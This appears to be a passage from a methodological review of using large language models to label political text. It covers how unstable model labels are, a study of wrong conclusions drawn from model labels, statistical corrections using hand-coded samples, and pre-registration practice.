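Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, call a result replicable if the same data, code and model produce it again, and robust if other reasonable models or prompts produce a similar one. Results from hosted models are hard to replicate because the company running the model can change it without notice. Recording the version and the prompt helps, according to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), but the old model may no longer be available. Researchers can avoid this problem by saving a copy of an open model. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera discuss tests by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling in which a locally installed Llama model varied less over several months than crowd workers did, while hosted models varied more.

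Even an unchanged model can give a different answer on a rerun. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore treat each run as one draw from a distribution, and recommend reporting the centre and spread of both the F1 scores and the final estimates over many runs. F1 alone isn't enough because it can stay the same while the errors move to other posts. If a model mislabels 50 posts in each of two runs, mostly posts by women in one run and by men in the other, F1 could be identical but a comparison of men and women would change.

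Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, measured how much small choices change a model's answers. They repeatedly showed models the same two business descriptions and asked which business was more likely to succeed, changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the prompt | Shift in answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Synonyms | 3 |
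| Restructured sentence with the same meaning | 8 to 28, depending on the wording compared |
| Asking which description is better written | 13 |
| Adding that a famous person backs the business, not an unknown one | 13 |
| Answering as a founder instead of an investor | 16 |
| Answering as an environmental activist instead of a founder | 85 |

The largest shifts are less worrying than they look, because an activist and a founder may well judge a business differently, and asking about the writing is a different question. All these tests also use a single pair of descriptions that is a close call, so the judgment flips more easily than it would for a typical post. The shifts from restructuring a sentence are the most relevant to a stance study, because nobody would expect restructuring to change the judgment.

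Camuffo and colleagues propose a protocol that covers five sources of variation in labels: a vague codebook, the prompt's wording and layout, the model's own preferences, how a program extracts the label from the answer, and how the researcher combines runs and model versions. To measure the variation, the researcher labels each text using several paraphrases of the prompt and one or more models, and reruns each combination several times. For a task with one label per text, the minimum is three paraphrases, ten reruns and one model, or 30 calls per text. The protocol recommends three to five paraphrases, 20 reruns and two models, or 120 to 200 calls per text. A majority vote combines the reruns, then the paraphrases, then the models.

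Doing the recommended number of runs on 100,000 posts takes at least 12 million calls, or four times as many if each run is a full pass through MSME. But Camuffo and colleagues allow a single run for the final labels once the researcher has fixed the rules for combining answers. A researcher could therefore do all the recommended runs on only a few hundred posts to learn how unstable the labels are.

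The protocol also includes an audit set, a fixed group of texts that the researcher relabels whenever the model or its settings change. If kappa between prompts or models falls below 0.4, people should review the texts or the researcher should revise the design. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using models at all where experts disagree for substantive reasons. Taken literally, that would rule out using models to label much political text.

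### How errors become wrong findings

Random errors and errors concentrated in one group affect a comparison differently. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records to test whether a drug raises the risk of a side effect. The true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0. Three simulated annotators then labelled whether each record mentioned the side effect.

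| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients and 1% in others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients and 30% in others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Random labelling errors pull the estimated difference between the groups towards zero. Errors concentrated in one group can push the estimate either way, and the accuracy figures don't show which. For example, missed sarcasm could distort a stance study if one party's supporters use more of it.

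### The LLM hacking study

Baumann and colleagues measured how often labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They used 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, including stance on climate change, hate speech and the ideology of party manifestos. Eighteen models, ranging from a 1-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o, labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

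They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran a regression on the human labels and one on each set of model labels. They counted the conclusion from a set of model labels as wrong if only one of the two regressions found a statistically significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions. They call such errors LLM hacking, by analogy with p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a significant result), though the term also covers honest mistakes.

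| Labels from | False positives (%) | Missed effects (%) | Reversed effects (%) | Overall risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Random labels | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns. It gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so it isn't simply the share of conclusions that were wrong. The risk was about 31% for the best models and about 50% for the smallest, which did hardly better than random labelling.

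Even when GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a difference, the estimated size was off by 40% on average, and only 2.7% of the estimates were within 10% of the true size. Accurate labels could still lead to wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 but a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. This risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some ideology and framing tasks, and was unrelated to how well people agreed on the labels.

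The strict definition of a wrong conclusion raises these figures. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the study counts a false positive, though the two results are nearly the same. False positives were most common in such cases, at close to 70% when the human p-value was just above 0.05. The three baselines are all random, so they don't show how often a second team of human coders would have reached a different conclusion from the first. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stay largely stable when they allow for uncertainty in the human results.

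They also removed every text on which the annotators disagreed, which makes the human labels a more reliable reference but leaves out contested text. The risk of wrong conclusions could well be higher for such text, and it would be harder to tell which ones are wrong.

#### Choosing the answer in advance

A dishonest researcher could push the error rate well above 31% by choosing the model and prompt that give the desired result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%. These rates come from around a hundred combinations per task, including very small models that a reviewer would question. With only the seven best models, a researcher could still produce a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses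 with no real difference and hide 68.1% of the real differences.

These results are consistent with the study's finding that prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance in the risk. The whole regression explained only 15.4% of the total variance, and the finding covers just two features of a prompt, whether it included examples and how detailed it was. Any effect of the prompt on accuracy counts under F1, which accounted for 7.7% of the explained variance. The finding shows that adding examples or detail won't make conclusions safe, but it doesn't show that wording is harmless.

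#### Newer models

Nobody seems to have rerun the full study on the strongest models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from Yang and Wang, who used eight models, including GPT-OSS-120B and the small Olmo 3 7B, to repeat the labelling in two published studies. In one, a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, human graders' essay scores gave an effect of 0.44. Every model's scores also gave a positive and significant effect, but a smaller one, between 0.19 and 0.35. GPT-OSS-120B agreed best with the human scores, with a correlation of 0.73, but its estimate of the effect was among the smaller ones. Gemma 3 27B came closest to the human estimate, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with the human scores.

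The other study examined how Russian state television assigns credit and blame for economic news. Labels from some models reproduced the original finding that officials get credit for good news, while labels from others pointed to officials getting the blame for bad news. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also found, on three datasets, that the choice of measurement can reverse the sign of a regression coefficient.

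Stronger models make fewer errors, so 31% probably overstates the risk for the best current models. But in the 2025 study the gains were already shrinking as models grew, and going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by only five percentage points. Even a few errors can also lead to a wrong conclusion if most of them fall in one group.

### Correcting the estimate with a hand-coded sample

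A researcher can correct an estimate without correcting every label. Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 posts as Against a policy, and a researcher hand-codes a random 500 of them.

| | Model: Against | Model: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded Against | 140 | 90 | 230 |
| Hand-coded other | 10 | 260 | 270 |
| Total | 150 | 350 | 500 |

The model disagrees with the hand coding on 100 posts, or 20%. Because it mostly misses Against posts, as a model with neutrality bias would, its estimate of the Against share is 16 points too low, at 30% rather than the 46% from hand coding. The standard error of the model's estimate is only about 0.5 points, so the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 29% to 31% and exclude the human figure.

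Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds the average error in the sample to the model's share:

corrected share = model's share of all posts + (human share of the sample − model's share of the sample)

Here the corrected share is 30 + (46 − 30), or 46%. This equals the human share in the sample because the model's share happens to be the same in the sample and in all the posts. If the random sample had contained fewer Against posts, with a model share of 28% and a human share of 44%, hand coding alone would give 44%. The correction would still give 46%, because it adds back the 2 points by which the model's share in the sample falls below its share in all the posts.

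The corrected estimate is a little more precise than hand coding alone. The difference between the human and model labels is +1 for 18% of posts, −1 for 2% and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.20 − 0.16², or 0.174, and √(0.174/500) is 1.87 points. Adding the small uncertainty in the model's share of all posts gives a standard error of about 1.9 points. The standard error for hand coding alone is √(0.46 × 0.54/500), or 2.2 points, and reducing it to 1.9 would take nearly 200 more hand-coded posts.

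A better model gives a bigger gain. If it disagreed with the hand coding on only 5% of posts, with errors balanced in both directions, the standard error would be about 1.1 points. If it disagreed on 30%, the standard error would be about 2.4 points, worse than ignoring the model. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a later version that avoids this by weighting the model's contribution:

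corrected share = human share of the sample + λ × (model's share of all posts − model's share of the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the model's labels. The best λ is the covariance between the human and model labels divided by the variance of the model's labels. In the example, λ is about 0.68 and the standard error falls to 1.8 points. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) adds that keeping the model's probability for each label, not just the most likely label, can make the correction more efficient, since a post with a 51% probability of Against then no longer counts the same as one with 99%.

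#### Regressions and targeted samples

Design-based supervised learning, from Egami and colleagues (2023), extends the idea to regressions. In its simplest form, it replaces each post's label with:

adjusted label = model label + (human label − model label) / sampling probability

The last term applies only to hand-coded posts. In the example, each post had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so each error found by hand-coding counts 20 times. A post that the model missed gets 0 + 20, or 20. A post that it wrongly labelled Against gets 1 − 20, or −19. All other posts keep the model's label. These values make no sense for individual posts, but they average to 46% over all 10,000. A regression that uses them as its outcome is free of the model's systematic error.

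This works no matter how biased the model is, as long as the researcher knows each post's chance of being selected for hand-coding and every post has some chance. The researcher can select difficult posts more often, but hand-coding only the posts on which several models disagree breaks the rule, because the other posts then have no chance of selection.

Confidence-driven inference, from Gligorić and colleagues, selects posts for hand coding more often when the model is more likely to have mislabelled them. The model outputs a confidence level with each label, and a small program trained on the hand-coded posts uses these levels to predict where the model is wrong. The method still chooses a tenth of the sample uniformly at random to keep the procedure stable. The final estimate adjusts for the unequal chances of selection and, like the weighted formula above, limits how much it relies on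 the model.

### False positives against missed effects

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. When they replaced some of the model's labels with human ones, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where no difference existed still gave a false positive. Confidence-driven inference reduced the false positive rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also lowered it substantially. But the corrected estimates missed or reversed real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points.

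Hand coding alone did surprisingly well. With 100 human labels and no model, the false positive rate was about 10%. Baumann and colleagues say that 100 human labels control false positives better than 100,000 model labels, although no task in their study had more than 10,000 texts. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk fell to about 20%, the lowest of any method.

That comparison is easy to misread, because a small sample gives few false positives mainly because it reveals few differences of any kind. Even random labels had a false positive rate of only 8%. If a researcher hand-codes 50 posts from each of two groups, the difference between the groups has to be about 20 percentage points to be significant. A study that size would nearly always miss a five-point difference.

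The reason the corrections did worse overall than hand coding alone is less clear, since a well-chosen weight should prevent that. The study averages over tasks on which the models' F1 ranged from about 0.2 to above 0.8, and a poor model adds little except noise. A hundred labels may also be too few to estimate a model's errors well. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera likewise found that correction restores valid results but loses precision, and that combining several open models recovers much of the loss. Good labels therefore still matter when a researcher plans to correct the estimate.

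Baumann and colleagues recommend human labels alone or confidence-driven inference for new discoveries. They suggest mixing human and model labels without correction when missing an effect is the bigger worry. The second approach is hard to accept for political text, because the uncorrected errors may favour one side.

Camuffo and colleagues suggest hand-coding 5% to 10% of the texts for a correction. A fixed number makes more sense than a percentage, because precision depends almost entirely on how many posts people code. In the example, 500 hand-coded posts would give a standard error of about 1.9 points whether the full collection had 10,000 posts or a million.

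### When there is no true label to correct towards

All three methods treat the human label as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) adapts one of them to human labels that contain errors. But a label can be an error only if a correct label exists, and a text with two defensible readings doesn't have one. If the hand coders in the example had read a tenth of the posts differently, the corrected share would have changed accordingly, and its standard error wouldn't reflect this dependence on their readings.

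*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes ambiguity-aware bounds instead. The researcher calculates the result twice, first with the ambiguous texts labelled to make it as low as possible, then with them labelled to make it as high as possible. Suppose 120 of 1,000 texts are ambiguous and 400 of the other 880 are positive. If all the ambiguous texts are negative, the share of positive texts is 400 in 1,000, or 40%. If they are all positive, it is 520 in 1,000, or 52%. Dropping the ambiguous texts would give a single figure of about 45%, which doesn't show this 12-point range. Sampling error would widen the range to roughly 37% to 55%.

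Comparisons between groups are more uncertain, because both groups' shares have a range. If another group's share lies between 34% and 44%, the first group could be anywhere from 4 points lower to 18 points higher. In a regression, the researcher works out whether labelling each ambiguous text positive would raise or lower the coefficient, then assigns the labels accordingly to find the coefficient's range.

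The researchers applied the method to a study of which countries present climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. They read a random 200 of the 4,525 speech segments and found 24 to be ambiguous. One called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but didn't mention the Security Council, which the definition also required. Instead of reading the rest, they used disagreement among seven open models to estimate which other segments were ambiguous. They then corrected that estimate with the 200 they had read, as design-based supervised learning does for labels. A regression on the models' labels and a corrected regression both gave narrow confidence intervals, but defensible ways of labelling the ambiguous segments could reverse the sign of the result.

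Bounds are a less drastic response to contested text than not labelling it, but they can be too wide to be useful. They cover the extreme case in which every ambiguous text gets the same label, which is unlikely. In the seven political science tasks with low agreement, the three students split on 37% of the texts. If all of those counted as ambiguous, the bounds on a share would be 37 points wide. Someone also has to decide which texts are ambiguous. The researchers advise marking doubtful cases as ambiguous, because marking a clear text as ambiguous only widens the bounds, while missing an ambiguous one makes them too narrow.

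A narrower alternative, from Egami and colleagues, is to pick one annotator's label at random for each text, recalculate the result, and repeat this many times. This suits disagreement that comes from mistakes. When annotators disagree because a text has more than one defensible reading, the method weights each reading by how many annotators happened to choose it, which is hard to justify with only three annotators.

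### Fixing the configuration and publishing every one tried

Corrections don't stop a researcher from trying 30 configurations and reporting the one with the desired result. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the hypotheses, models, prompts, settings and selection rules before the analysis, then publishing the results of every configuration tried. Registration alone leaves the result dependent on one arbitrary choice, so the other results are needed to show how much that choice matters. Current practice falls far short of this, and 48 of the 85 papers in their review that recommended labelling with models ignored validation altogether.

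A sensible order of work would be:

1. Revise the codebook and prompts on a small set of hand-coded posts, without testing the hypotheses.
2. Register the main configuration, a few defensible alternatives and the method of correction.
3. Hand-code a new random sample.
4. Label all the posts and calculate the corrected result.
5. Repeat the analysis with the alternatives and publish all the results.

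The sample in step 3 has to be new. The model will make fewer errors on the posts the researcher used to revise the prompt than on the rest, so a correction based on those posts would be too small.

The checklist from Camuffo and colleagues also asks for the model's version and date, the settings, the share of invalid answers, the results on the audit set, and both the uncorrected and corrected estimates. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera add to this list the code, codebooks, training data and any models the researchers trained. Releasing the human labels separately from the model's lets others redo the correction with a different method.

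Staged pipelines need fuller records. For MSME, a researcher has to save the retrieved background, the label definitions and each expert's output. The pipeline also gives a researcher more ways to go wrong, deliberately or not. If each of its four prompts per post has three defensible wordings, there are 81 possible pipelines even with a single model.

For a high-stakes question, a researcher can also commit to running the registered analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards, since nobody can tune a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet. The prompts may not suit the new model, so the plan should set a minimum level of agreement between the model's labels and the hand coding.
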